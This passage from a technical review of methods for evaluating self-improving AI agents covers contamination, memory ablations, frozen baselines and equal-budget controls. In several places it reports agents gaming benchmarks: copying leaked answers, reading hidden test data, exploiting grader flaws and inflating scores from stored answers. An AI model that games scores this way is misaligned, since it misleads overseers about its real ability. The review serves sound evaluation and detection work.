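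Agents that can look up answers during a test pose a separate problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees of this contamination: a search may return links to a copy of the benchmark, a page with the question, or a page with both the question and the answer. They tested agents on six sets of medical questions. On one older set, MedMCQA, their main agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and got more than 95% of those right.

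The effect on overall scores was smaller, at most 4%, partly because the agent would have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway, since it scored 72% on MedMCQA without web access. The estimate assumes that leaked questions are about as difficult as the others, which may not be true.

The leak can grow as a learning agent is used, because the agent can save the answer or the page's address, while a frozen agent has to find the page again each time. Cutting off internet access is the safest remedy, but it rules out many realistic tasks. Terminal-Bench 3.0 allows access and instructs agents not to look for solutions to specific tasks, which its developers call "surprisingly effective". They still removed two tasks from version 4.0 because solutions were public, so evaluators should also check the search logs.

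### Shortcuts to the score

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a general requirement they call protocol validity. A score supports a claim about an ability only if an agent needs that ability to earn the score. The requirement covers everything that affects the result, including the files an agent can read, the feedback it receives and how the grader awards points.

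A failure usually has three steps: the benchmark exposes a shortcut, the agent exploits it, and the score misleads readers about the agent's ability. An auditor needs evidence for each step. If an agent opens a hidden file but doesn't use the contents in its answer, the score is still sound. But a score can also mislead when the agent hasn't exploited anything. In one case, an agent read a book chapter and submitted no summary, and the grader gave the empty submission full marks.

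Shao and colleagues measure the inflation, G, by comparing scores on the same task:

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

They applied these ideas to 2,385 traces (saved records of what an agent did in a run) from 15 agent benchmarks. Software picked out suspicious steps, a language model judged whether each one formed part of the chain, and further checks confirmed that the evidence the model cited existed. On 53 traces that people had also labeled, the method caught 29 of 38 cases of copying, missing about a quarter, and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions.

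The misleading runs in the table below come from the audits that covered all their traces. The inflation figures, on a scale from 0 to 1, come from five separate cases that had a comparison score.

| Source of the shortcut | What it gives the agent | Misleading runs | Inflation in the paired cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer source | A public answer or nearly complete solution | 303 | 0.447 |
| Hidden state | Test data or settings that the agent should not see | 36 | – |
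| Generation mechanism | Patterns in how a program generates the tasks | 7 | 0.621 |
| Evaluation pipeline | Credit from a flaw in grading or timing | 6 | 0.859 and 1.00 |
| Interaction feedback | Clues from repeated responses by the grader | 0 | 0.835 |

The five cases show how large the inflation can be, but not how large it usually is. One is a test that Shao and colleagues constructed, and two come from the developers of another benchmark.

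The headline rates also need careful reading. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, 331 of the 494 successful runs (67.0%) had misleading scores, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. That rate excludes the unsuccessful runs among the 960 attempts. On AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, 66.7% is the share of tasks that had a shortcut available (24 of 36), and on some of those the agent did the work without using the shortcut.

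Among the other groups of traces, SWE-bench Verified had the highest share of misleading runs, at 23 of 106 (21.7%). Terminal-Bench had 4 of 52, and five groups had none. Shao and colleagues selected the SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench traces because they looked suspicious, so neither figure estimates how common misleading runs are across the whole benchmark.

### Why a learning agent is more exposed

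Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, and a shortcut works on 40 that an agent would otherwise fail. An agent that doesn't know the shortcut has a one in ten chance of discovering it on each of those 40. A frozen agent starts afresh on every task, so it gets about 4 undeserved passes. A learning agent that writes the shortcut down after its first success gets about 31. The evaluator would measure a 27-point gain with no increase in ability, and the learning agent's score would rise over the sequence as it would if the agent were learning to do the tasks.

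A loop that keeps whichever version of an agent scores highest can have the same effect, because it also keeps changes that make cheating easier. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that agents with a true pass rate of 68% scored 100% after reading stored answers in their environment.

Some experiments have tested memory's effect directly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents with records of past successes and failures sometimes followed simple rules associated with past success, even when the result was unsafe. The same models without memory showed no unsafe behavior in that test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) ran a similar test on 11 models in sales, service, medicine and finance, and unsafe behavior again rose sharply after the agents accumulated memories. Both experiments measured unsafe behavior rather than inflated benchmark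 scores, so they support the mechanism but don't show how much it would add to a measured gain.

An agent can cheat less as it improves. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an agent's harness was rewritten repeatedly. The initial version exploited the scoring in 55% of 38 held-out programming cases, an intermediate version in 39% and a later version in 32%. The researchers used one signal to guide the agent within a task and a separate one to select changes to the agent. This separation may have reduced the cheating, but the experiment doesn't identify which rewrites caused the decline.

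### Learning the task or learning the interface

An agent can also raise its score without cheating if it learns superficial details of a benchmark, such as the exact wording of its commands. Gu and colleagues tested for this in 16 environments from AgentBench and AgentGym. They renamed the actions but kept the tasks, the effects of each action and the written descriptions of those effects the same. In one version the new names were synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and in the other they were meaningless symbols, so an agent had to rely on the descriptions.

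They compared ordinary models with models that other researchers had trained on recorded runs of AgentBench tasks. The table gives scores with the original names, the synonyms and the symbols, in that order.

| Model | Trained on recorded runs | Web shopping | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 46.0 / 56.4 / 50.5 | 57.3 / 53.3 / 55.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 48.3 / 44.3 / 38.3 | 49.3 / 47.7 / 49.3 |
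| GPT-5-mini | No | 36.2 / 34.2 / 1.3 | 59.0 / 58.0 / 58.7 |
| AgentLM-14b | Yes | 61.2 / 4.4 / 3.1 | 38.0 / 38.3 / 38.3 |
| AgentLM-70b | Yes | 50.2 / 2.3 / 0.0 | 42.0 / 2.0 / 13.3 |

On the original web shopping tasks, AgentLM-14b had the best score in the table. When synonyms replaced the action names, it failed almost everywhere, while none of the ordinary models changed by more than 10.4 points. Failed runs in the AgentGym environments show how this happens: trained agents kept entering the old action names even after error messages had given them the new ones. But AgentLM-14b's database scores didn't fall, so training on recorded runs does not always have this effect. GPT-5-mini's score collapsed when symbols replaced the names, which suggests that renaming can make a task harder for reasons unrelated to training. An evaluator therefore has to run the frozen agent on the altered tasks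 too.

Gu and colleagues could make that comparison for Qwen3-14B, which they trained themselves on recorded runs from AgentGym. In a science simulator, training raised the model's score by 26.6 points with the original names, 14.3 with synonyms and 4.2 with symbols, so much of the apparent gain depended on familiar names. In AgentGym's version of web shopping, the corresponding gains were 79.3, 74.6 and 72.1 points, so what the model learned there mostly did not depend on the names.

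Scores on the original and altered tasks can also move in opposite directions during training. When Gu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on recorded AgentBench runs, its score on the original database tasks rose early on while its score with altered names fell. The score with altered names later recovered. An evaluator who chose a checkpoint by the original score alone could have picked a more brittle agent.

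These results concern changes to weights. An agent that stores exact commands in its notes could be brittle for the same reason, though it may be able to correct a note more easily. Whether this brittleness counts against the agent depends on the claim. If a company wants an agent to master its internal software, knowing the commands is part of the job. But a claim that the agent has become better at shopping or database work in general requires a gain that persists when the names change.

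### When the suite changes during the experiment

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after the repairs. The rankings barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. That is reassuring for comparing agents on a leaderboard, but tracking one agent over time requires comparable scores.

They were not. The line that best fits the 19 pairs of scores is:

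score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

An agent that scored 60% on the old version would therefore score about 64.5% on the new one without learning anything. An evaluator can't just subtract this difference, because it varies between agents. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness scored more than 7 points above the line, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs made little difference to agents that could rarely solve hard tasks.

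Changes outside the instructions and tests can also affect scores. The company Z.ai had earlier adjusted the software environments of all 89 tasks and reported that this alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

A suite can also change without a new version number. This happened to the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that relied on outside software or data. The release note for version 2.1 lists nine of these tasks, and the later paper lists twelve. If such a task breaks halfway through an experiment, the learning agent will seem to have forgotten how to do it. An evaluator who tested the frozen agent only at the start can't tell a broken task from forgetting. If the frozen agent is run alongside each checkpoint, its score will drop too, which points to the task as the cause.

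When someone finds a broken task during an experiment, the evaluator can drop it from every result, including the frozen agent's, or repair it and rerun every checkpoint. The evaluator should not mix results from before and after the repair. If only the grader was wrong, regrading saved work takes less compute than rerunning the checkpoints, but it is enough only if the agent never saw the grades. A learning agent that received wrong grades may have stored wrong lessons from them, and correcting the grades doesn't remove those lessons from its memory.

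### A procedure to follow before the first measurement

1. **Pin the versions.** Record the version of the suite, a digital fingerprint of each task, the container images, and the time and memory limits. Do the same for every model involved, including any model that grades or plays a user. Then run the suite's own reference solutions. In Buchanan and colleagues' audit, every task that had broken through outside changes also broke its reference solution, whereas language-model reviewers often disagreed about which tasks had this fault.

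2. **Rerun a reference agent.** Use the frozen agent, and run it several times before the experiment to see how much its score varies. Run it again with each checkpoint. If its score moves well outside the earlier range, look for a change in the suite or the model before interpreting the learning agent's result.

3. **Read a sample of traces from both agents.** *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has a useful scheme for failures, which separates mistakes by the agent from grader errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence to decide. Read successes too, starting with the tasks that only the learning agent passes, and search its memory for stored answers or notes about the grader. A language model can do the first pass, but people should check what it flags. Only 57% of the tasks that Buchanan and colleagues' automated workflow flagged were among those that the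 maintainers finally repaired.

4. **Test altered copies of some tasks.** Change action names, file names, numbers or the order of the data without changing the skill the task requires. Check that each copy has a working solution, then run both agents on the originals and the copies. If the gain is 15 points on the originals and 3 on the copies, most of it depends on details of the original tasks.

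## Setting up the comparison with frozen agents and switched-off memory

After pinning the suite, the evaluator can run the frozen agent on it alongside the learning agent. Many evaluators run the frozen agent only once, at the beginning, which gives them the starting level. Running the learning agent with an empty memory at the same time is also useful. If the frozen agent scores 40% and the learning agent scores 44% before it has any experience, the extra 4 points come from something in its harness, such as an added instruction to plan ahead.

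Rerunning the frozen agent at every checkpoint reveals drift, meaning changes in the model service, the environment or the grader.

The frozen agent also helps to detect side effects of learning, provided that the evaluator tests both agents in domains where the learning agent has not practiced. An agent that has spent months on databases may get worse at web shopping if it keeps retrieving database notes while it shops. Suppose the two agents score as follows:

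| Domain | Agent | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases (practiced) | Learning | 40 | 58 | +18 |
| Databases (practiced) | Frozen | 40 | 43 | +3 |
| Web shopping (not practiced) | Learning | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| Web shopping (not practiced) | Frozen | 60 | 62 | +2 |

### Gain and difference in differences

The gain on databases in June is 58 − 43 = 15 points. The difference in differences is the learning agent's change minus the frozen agent's change:

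(58 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 15

The two measures agree because the agents started with the same score. On web shopping, both measures give −5. The learning agent's own score fell by only 3 because drift offset part of the loss.

The two measures disagree when the starting levels differ. If the learning agent had scored 44 on databases in January, its gain in June would still be 15, but the difference in differences would be 14 − 3 = 11. The agent had the other 4 points before it learned anything, so 11 is the better estimate of what experience added.

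That estimate is accurate only if drift affects both agents equally. If a model update improves the use of long notes, the learning agent benefits more, and the subtraction doesn't fully remove the update's effect. The difference in differences is also noisier than the plain gain, because it combines four scores instead of two. If each score has an independent standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 2 points, the plain gain has a standard error of 2.8 points and the difference in differences 4.0. When the agents are identical at the start, the plain gain is the better choice.

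### Dividing by headroom

A 15-point gain is impossible for an agent that starts at 90%. To compare agents with different starting levels, researchers often divide the gain by the headroom:

normalized gain = (learning agent's score − frozen agent's score) / (highest possible score − frozen agent's score)

Normalized gain is the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that an agent closes. An agent that goes from 40 to 55 out of 100 has a normalized gain of 15/60 = 0.25. One that goes from 85 to 92 gains fewer points but has a higher normalized gain of 7/15 = 0.47.

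The ratio becomes unreliable near the ceiling. On a suite of 50 tasks, if the frozen agent solves 48 and the learning agent 49, one extra task produces a normalized gain of 0.5. Broken tasks also distort the ratio. If 5 of the 100 points are impossible to earn, the gain for the agent that went from 85 to 92 should be 0.70 instead of 0.47, while the other agent's changes only from 0.25 to 0.27. Losses are better reported in points, because dividing them by headroom can make a smaller loss look worse than a larger one. A fall of 7 points from 85 would count as −0.47, and a fall of 15 points from 40 as −0.25.

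A single ratio can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested coding agents on 111 tasks, with four runs per task, with and without a lesson from earlier work on the same software project. It included only tasks where such a lesson had helped another model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate was 67.1% either way, so both the gain and the normalized gain were zero. But the lessons added 26 successful runs on tasks that the agent sometimes failed without them, and lost 26 on tasks that it always solved without them.

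Some of this pattern is chance, since a task solved four times out of four can only get worse on a retest. Replacing the lesson with an irrelevant text gives a rough estimate of how much, with 7 more successful runs on the harder tasks and 22 fewer on the others. So most of the improvement on the harder tasks seems to come from the lessons, but most of the loss would probably have happened with any added text.

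### What other comparison arms rule out

Comparing the learning agent with a frozen one can show that the learning agent does better, but not which part of it is responsible. To find out, an evaluator adds more comparison arms and tests each on the same tasks.

| Arm | What the agent has during the test | Explanation for the gain that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | Everything the learning agent has, except access to its memory | The gain comes from another change, such as a rewritten prompt |
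| Raw history | Unedited records of earlier tasks | Any record of the past would help as much as the agent's lessons |
| Irrelevant or shuffled memory | Text in the usual place and format, with the wrong content | Extra text changes the agent's behavior whatever its content |

For the memory-off arm, the evaluator copies a checkpoint and blocks access to the memory during the test only. If the agent only keeps notes, this nearly recreates the frozen agent. The arm is more informative when the agent has changed in several ways. Suppose an agent has written notes and also rewritten its harness, and it scores 58 with its notes, 50 without them, and 43 as a frozen agent. Removing the notes lowers the score by 8 points, and the other 7 points of the gain over the frozen agent come from the new harness. This split is only approximate, because the new harness may depend on the notes and work badly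 without them.

Giving an agent its raw history can be a surprisingly strong baseline. In *APEX*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) let agents attempt each of WebArena's 812 web tasks five times and averaged the last three attempts. The frozen agent kept nothing between attempts, another had transcripts of its past attempts in view, and the others used various learning methods. Reflexion, in which the agent writes a reflection after each attempt, scored below the plain transcripts on all five groups of websites. On the GitLab tasks, the frozen agent scored 36.3%, the agent with transcripts 53.9%, and APEX, the researchers' own method, 60.2%. APEX scored 23.9 points higher than the frozen agent, but adding transcripts alone gained 17.6 points.

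Reflection can still be useful. Reflexion beat the transcripts on all nine text-adventure games in the same study. It also often had a higher average score than the frozen agent but a lower best score. In a small maze, it settled on a route to a reward of 40 and never found the room worth 80, which the frozen agent sometimes reached. Where exploration matters, evaluators should report the best score as well as the mean. They should also count tokens, because long transcripts use many of them and the arms need comparable token budgets.

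### Experiments with irrelevant and shuffled memories

An irrelevant memory serves as a placebo. In *VibeMemBench*, three models given a fixed passage about dumplings, sunny weather and a cat on a sofa scored 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than with no memory. Real lessons raised the scores of four out of five models by 1.1 to 4.5 points, so adding text alone can't explain those gains, though all the differences are small enough to be chance. The passage was not matched to the lessons in length, which can matter. Deleting random lines from long, unhelpful memories helped agents recover nearly as many successes as deleting the lines that looked like misleading instructions.

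*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) used a memory about houseplants in a study of which news outlets models cite. Across six models, the memory caused no detectable change in any of five outcomes. Two individual models seemed to respond, with p-values of about 0.02. But six models and five outcomes allow 30 comparisons, so one or two results below 0.05 would be expected by chance.

In the broadest study, *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four memory systems with 13 models in nine environments. They distinguished raw experience (step-by-step records of successful tasks) from condensed experience (short lessons drawn from past tasks). They emptied the memories, shuffled the steps of the records, swapped in irrelevant content, corrupted parts of the lessons, or replaced the lessons with meaningless symbols. Agents generally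 did much worse when the raw records were empty or irrelevant, but tampering with the lessons usually made little difference.

One of the four systems, ReasoningBank, stores only lessons. On WebArena, removing them lowered its success rate in all four groups of websites tested. Replacing them with irrelevant lessons, or even strings of symbols, barely lowered the scores and sometimes raised them slightly. An evaluator who ran only a memory-off arm would have missed this second result and concluded that the lessons worked. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may benefit from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text, rather than from the advice. Their corruption test is weaker evidence because it left much of each lesson readable.

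The result doesn't apply to every kind of memory. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tested agents trained to keep notes during long tasks by replacing their saved notes partway through. Blank notes lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 points, and notes of the same length from a different task lowered it by 11.5. These drops show that the agents used the content of their notes. But the notes were for the task in progress, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents improved from one task to the next.

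An evaluator can also keep the memory and change the task. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) paired individual memories with tasks they contained an answer to, with matched control tasks, and with random tasks. The memories helped in 36.0% of the relevant pairings, 6.8% of the matched ones and 9.4% of the random ones. This design is useful when an evaluator can't write a convincing fake memory. It also tests whether a memory helps because of its content, in which case the benefit should be concentrated in the tasks that content bears on.

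### EvoPathBench: testing saved checkpoints

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) combines several of these comparisons in a benchmark called EvoPathBench. Agents trade in a simulated market that imitates real trading data. The score is the return on the account, minus penalties for breaking risk limits. The model and tools stay fixed, and only the agent's memories or skills can change.

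Each agent works through a sequence of five learning episodes. The researchers save its state before the first episode and after each one, which gives six checkpoints. They test a read-only copy of each checkpoint on held-out episodes, and the agent never receives the results. The benchmark has 1,800 sequences of three types:

- **Accumulation:** all five episodes involve one kind of market, such as one with a persistent trend. The test is whether the agent does better in new episodes of that kind, and in shifted ones where the presentation of the data or the competing traders have changed.
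- **Interference:** two episodes of one kind come before three unrelated ones. The test is whether the agent keeps what it learned first.
- **Reversal:** three episodes follow one rule and two follow the opposite rule. The test is whether the agent adapts.

Two comparisons accompany every test. One subtracts the score of a baseline agent that goes through the same sequence without keeping anything. The other subtracts the score of the same checkpoint with its memory or skills switched off. The main results, on the benchmark's own scale, were:

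| Method | Gain, similar episodes | Gain, shifted episodes | Memory on minus off | Extra loss after unrelated learning | Adaptation after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 0.54 | −0.06 | 0.16 | −0.69 | 0.02 |
| Reflection | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.02 | −0.36 | −0.33 |
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.46 | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.31 | 0.72 |
| Consolidated Memory | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.26 | −0.18 |
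| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | 1.24 | −0.21 | 0.28 |
| SkillX | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.09 | −0.66 | 0.19 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.45 | −0.48 | 0.23 |
| SkillGrad | 0.56 | −0.38 | 0.01 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

Most methods that improved on similar episodes lost that advantage when conditions shifted. SkillOpt and SkillGrad fell below the baseline, which suggests that they had learned details of the training episodes. SkillBoost had the largest gains on both kinds of episode, and most of its advantage disappeared when the researchers removed its skills. Lin and colleagues also developed SkillBoost, so an independent test would be useful.

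The SkillOpt results show how each comparison can be used to check the other. Only SkillOpt's skill document changed, so without it the agent should score about the same as the baseline. But if the on-minus-off figure weights similar and shifted episodes equally, SkillOpt scored about 0.28 above the baseline without its document. That difference is larger than several of the gains in the table, so there is little reason to trust the smaller gains.

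A frozen agent is necessary even for measuring forgetting. The frozen baseline has no memory to lose, yet its score fell in 23.6% of cases between the checkpoint after the second episode and the final one, because the model's decisions vary. The researchers therefore subtracted the baseline's average loss from each method's. Only SkillOpt lost more than the baseline. Its score fell in fewer cases (20.8%), but the falls averaged 5.6, compared with 3.1 for the baseline.

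Lin and colleagues measured adaptation with a difference in differences, subtracting the baseline's change from the agent's change after it saw the new rule. Single-Evidence Memory, which makes a rule from a single episode, had the largest improvement. But it started 0.63 below the baseline and finished only 0.09 above it, so most of the improvement came from closing the initial gap. None of the adaptation results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

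Average gains are also a poor guide to how any one trained agent will perform. The researchers tested one SkillBoost checkpoint 50 times on a similar episode and 50 times on a shifted one. It beat the baseline in 43 runs on the similar episode but lost in 48 runs on the shifted one, even though SkillBoost's average gain on shifted episodes was positive. In a separate test, changing only the order of five learning episodes turned SkillOpt's overall gain of 5.6 into a loss of 3.9. All these results come from simulated trading with two models, so it is unknown whether they hold for coding or office work.

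### PAST-Bench: why the on-off difference is not enough

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, August 2026) tests personal assistants that keep memories between sessions. It has 204 episodes in 26 task families. Each episode starts in a fresh session, so information carries over only if the agent saved it or the researchers stored it for the agent. In one family, an early episode establishes that outside observers must not receive a meeting's source note. In a later episode, the agent is asked to share such a note and is not reminded of the rule.

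Each test episode is run with access to retained state on and off, keeping the model, prompt, tools, grader and random seed the same. The run without access is the baseline, rather than the agent's score on the first episode, because later episodes are different tasks. In an assistant framework called Hermes, all seven models scored 0.13 to 0.24 higher with access, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 gained the most, from 0.51 to 0.75.

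Xue and colleagues argue, however, that this difference alone is not enough to show learning. An agent might exploit a shortcut in the prompt, reuse an outdated fact that happens to fit, or succeed by using a different kind of memory from the one being tested. Each family therefore includes control episodes that remove the earlier information, add distractions, or offer outdated memories or the wrong skill. The researchers count a difference as evidence only if it is larger than these alternative explanations could produce.

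A "mechanism-evidence" score combines five measures of how the agent got its result, including whether it saved the right information, retrieved it, used it correctly and avoided saving irrelevant material. With the same model, Hermes and another framework, nanobot, both had an on-off difference of 0.13. Hermes improved on all four of the benchmark's abilities, while nanobot gained mostly from replacing outdated information and did slightly worse at reusing procedures. The mechanism-evidence score was 0.64 for Hermes and 0.57 for nanobot.

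The mechanism score also has a weakness. It is not independent of performance, because three of its five parts depend on whether the agent's answers were correct or how well it scored. The researchers acknowledge that the score doesn't prove that a saved item caused a success, and they propose testing this by deleting, replacing or corrupting individual items. Zhao and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, which show that such tests are needed because an agent can save a lesson, retrieve it and succeed without depending on what the lesson says.

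The difference between an agent's scores with memory on and off can grow even as the agent gets worse. In PAST-Bench, the researchers added a rule to Hermes that made the agent consult its memory before answering questions about the past. The difference rose from 0.13 to 0.17, but only because the score with memory off fell further (from 0.53 to 0.38) than the score with memory on (from 0.66 to 0.55). The modified agent depended more on its memory, and an evaluator who published only the difference would report this as progress. Evaluators should therefore publish both scores next to the difference, along with the score of a frozen agent in the original harness.

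## Giving the frozen agent the same budget

A learning agent usually uses more resources than the frozen agent it is compared with. It may have tried each task several times, seen test results, or used millions of tokens revising its notes. If the frozen agent gets one attempt and no feedback, the difference in their scores reflects both what the learning agent learned and what any agent could have done with the extra resources. An equal-budget control is a frozen agent that gets the same compute, attempts and feedback as the learning agent.

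### Success over repeated attempts

Suppose an agent has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success in all k attempts = pᵏ

With p = 0.3 and k = 5, the chance of at least one success is 0.83 and the chance that all five attempts succeed is 0.002. An evaluator who counts the learning agent's best result from five attempts but gives the frozen agent only one would measure a gain of 53 percentage points even if the agent had learned nothing.

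Retries help real agents much less than they would if every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol without memory on four WebArena sites, with eight attempts per task. It succeeded in 64.3% of attempts and solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once. Under those two assumptions, it would have solved nearly 100% of them at least once.

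Failures cluster on particular tasks. The agent failed about a quarter of the tasks all eight times, and on the rest it succeeded in about 87% of attempts (64.3 / 73.6). The formula therefore has to use each task's own success rate, not the average for the suite. An agent that always solves 30 tasks out of 100 and never solves the others has the same average as an agent with a 30% chance on every task. After five attempts at each task, the first agent will still have solved 30 tasks, while the second will have solved about 83.

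This clustering helps distinguish learning from retrying. If a frozen agent fails a task eight times and the learning agent then solves it eight times, extra attempts are unlikely to explain the difference. Song and colleagues report this result for four GitLab tasks, after their agent had stored a lesson about adding members to a project. However, they chose the example to illustrate their method. The judge that guides the agent's memory on WebArena also sees the reference answers, so some of that information may end up in the lessons.

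They also propose that every self-evolving method should have to outperform direct retries under the same feedback and the same definition of success. Their own method, Hippo, averaged 71.8% per attempt on the four sites, above the memoryless agent's 64.3% but below the 73.6% that agent reached with eight tries. The comparison with the eight-try score is unfair to Hippo because it sets an average attempt against the best of eight. The per-attempt comparison matches the number of attempts but not the feedback, since the memoryless agent learned nothing from the reference answers. The result on SWE-bench Verified is cleaner because the judge there is given no correct answers or test results. Hippo still raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate per attempt from 81.5% to 88.5%.

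### Harness evolution against plain retries

Harness evolution is a loop in which a model reads records of past attempts, edits the agent's harness, and tries again. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) objected that earlier studies had not compared harness evolution with plain retries at the same budget, and had reported scores on the same benchmarks that guided the edits. They ran the missing comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each of four methods had five attempts per task and started from a harness with only a command-line tool. The scores below are percentages, averaged over the three models and two runs.

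| Method | How it uses five attempts | Without tests | With tests | With tests, at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | – | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | Makes five independent attempts and picks one | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | Bases each attempt on a summary of the last | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | Edits one harness for all tasks between rounds | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
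| Harness scaling | Edits a separate harness for each task between attempts | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, the agents had to judge their own work. Parallel sampling helped all three models, while harness evolution scored slightly below a single attempt on average and lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, the agents learned whether each attempt had passed, and the tests could be used to select a successful one. Parallel sampling again beat harness evolution by a wide margin.

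The 12.3-point gap between parallel sampling (82.0%) and harness evolution (69.7%) compares different measures. Parallel sampling's score counts a success in any of five attempts, while harness evolution's comes from single attempts with the selected harness. When both methods get credit for any success in five, the gap shrinks to 3.0 points. Harness evolution still shows no advantage, but it looks much worse only when the measures differ.

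Wang and colleagues also tested whether an evolved harness helps on new tasks. They used 45 tasks to evolve the harness, 10 to choose the best version, and 34 held-out tasks to test it. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution, with changes of +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points for the three models. Many of the edits they examined recorded fixes for particular tasks, such as a command sequence or a fact about a dataset, that would be of little use on other tasks. But with only 34 tasks, each task is worth 2.9 points, so they could have missed a small improvement. Harness evolution also showed no consistent advantage when they doubled the budget to ten attempts, which they tried only with Claude Opus 4.6.

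The same researchers found clear gains in games. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal, and EdgeBench, which includes longer games and simulators, such as one about running a theme park. The control refined its play with a fixed harness, while the other agent could also revise its harness during the game.

| Benchmark and model | Fixed harness | Revised harness | Relative improvement |
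|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 38.2 | 81% |
| EdgeBench games, Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.3 | 54.7 | 13.3% |
| EdgeBench games, GPT-5.4 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 8.5% |

On average, revision improved scores by about 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on EdgeBench. Wang and colleagues explain the contrast with Terminal-Bench by noting that the games leave a lot of room for improvement, require adaptation to unfamiliar rules, and give detailed feedback. On Terminal-Bench, a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that the models can solve. The ARC-AGI-3 records support this explanation. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had trouble comparing symbols visually, and it cleared only one of six levels in 1,415 actions when it could revise only its memory. When it could also write tools, it wrote one to match the symbols and cleared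 all six levels in 256 actions.

On ARC-AGI-3, "the same budget" meant the same maximum of 2,000 game actions. Neither the budget nor the score counted the tokens an agent spent writing and running tools, and the fixed agent might also have made good use of extra tokens. The agents also revised their harness for the same game in which they were scored. The gains therefore show that building tools can be a better use of a long task than refining one's play, but they don't show that the agent would start the next game any better.

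### The opposite result from EvoMAS

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *EvoMAS* that evolution beats retries on SWE-bench Verified. For each task, their system picks several agent-team designs from a pool, runs them, and uses a language model to diagnose weaknesses and alter or combine the designs. A model then selects the winner, which is added to the pool for later tasks along with a note on what worked.

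| Model | Method | Tokens per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Single agent | 2.3 million | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Single agent, run in a loop | 29 million | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best of 6 attempts | 24 million | 37.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best of 10 attempts | 40 million | 37.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EvoMAS | 29 million | 42.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Single agent, run in a loop | 31 million | 71.4% |
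| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | EvoMAS | 31 million | 79.1% |

The best-of-10 control is fairly strong because it uses more tokens than EvoMAS and the same kind of judge to choose the answer. The loop is a weaker control. According to the paper, it counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, yet it solved no more tasks than a single run while using twelve times the tokens. Best of 6 solved 37.0% of tasks, so at least that many can be solved within six fresh attempts, and the loop probably didn't make fresh attempts. EvoMAS's 7.7-point lead with Claude 4.5 Sonnet is uncertain, because the loop is the only equal-budget control for that model and the paper's appendix gives EvoMAS 72.2% in what appears to be the same setup.

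Several differences from Wang and colleagues' experiment could explain the disagreement:

- **The starting point.** Wang and colleagues began with one command-line tool. The EvoMAS pool began with human-designed teams, including one called MetaGPT that solves 40.9% of the tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and no evolution. Most of the 9.1-point lead over a single agent was therefore available from the start.
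- **The model making the changes.** Wang and colleagues used the same model for the work and the edits. In EvoMAS, the default model for designing and judging the teams was Claude 4 Sonnet, which is newer than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents doing the work. The best-of-10 control got help from the judge but not from the designer.
- **Experience during the test.** Wang and colleagues froze the harness before the held-out test, while EvoMAS kept adding to its pool and memory as it went through the test tasks. On a set of reasoning problems, EvoMAS scored 40.4% with this accumulation switched off and 49.1% with it on, compared with 36.6% for a single agent.

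The last difference matters most for a claim about learning. On the reasoning problems, 8.7 points of the system's 12.5-point gain over a single agent depended on what it carried over from earlier problems. The same kind of comparison on SWE-bench Verified would be better evidence of learning than the lead over best-of-10, which also includes the benefit of good starting designs.

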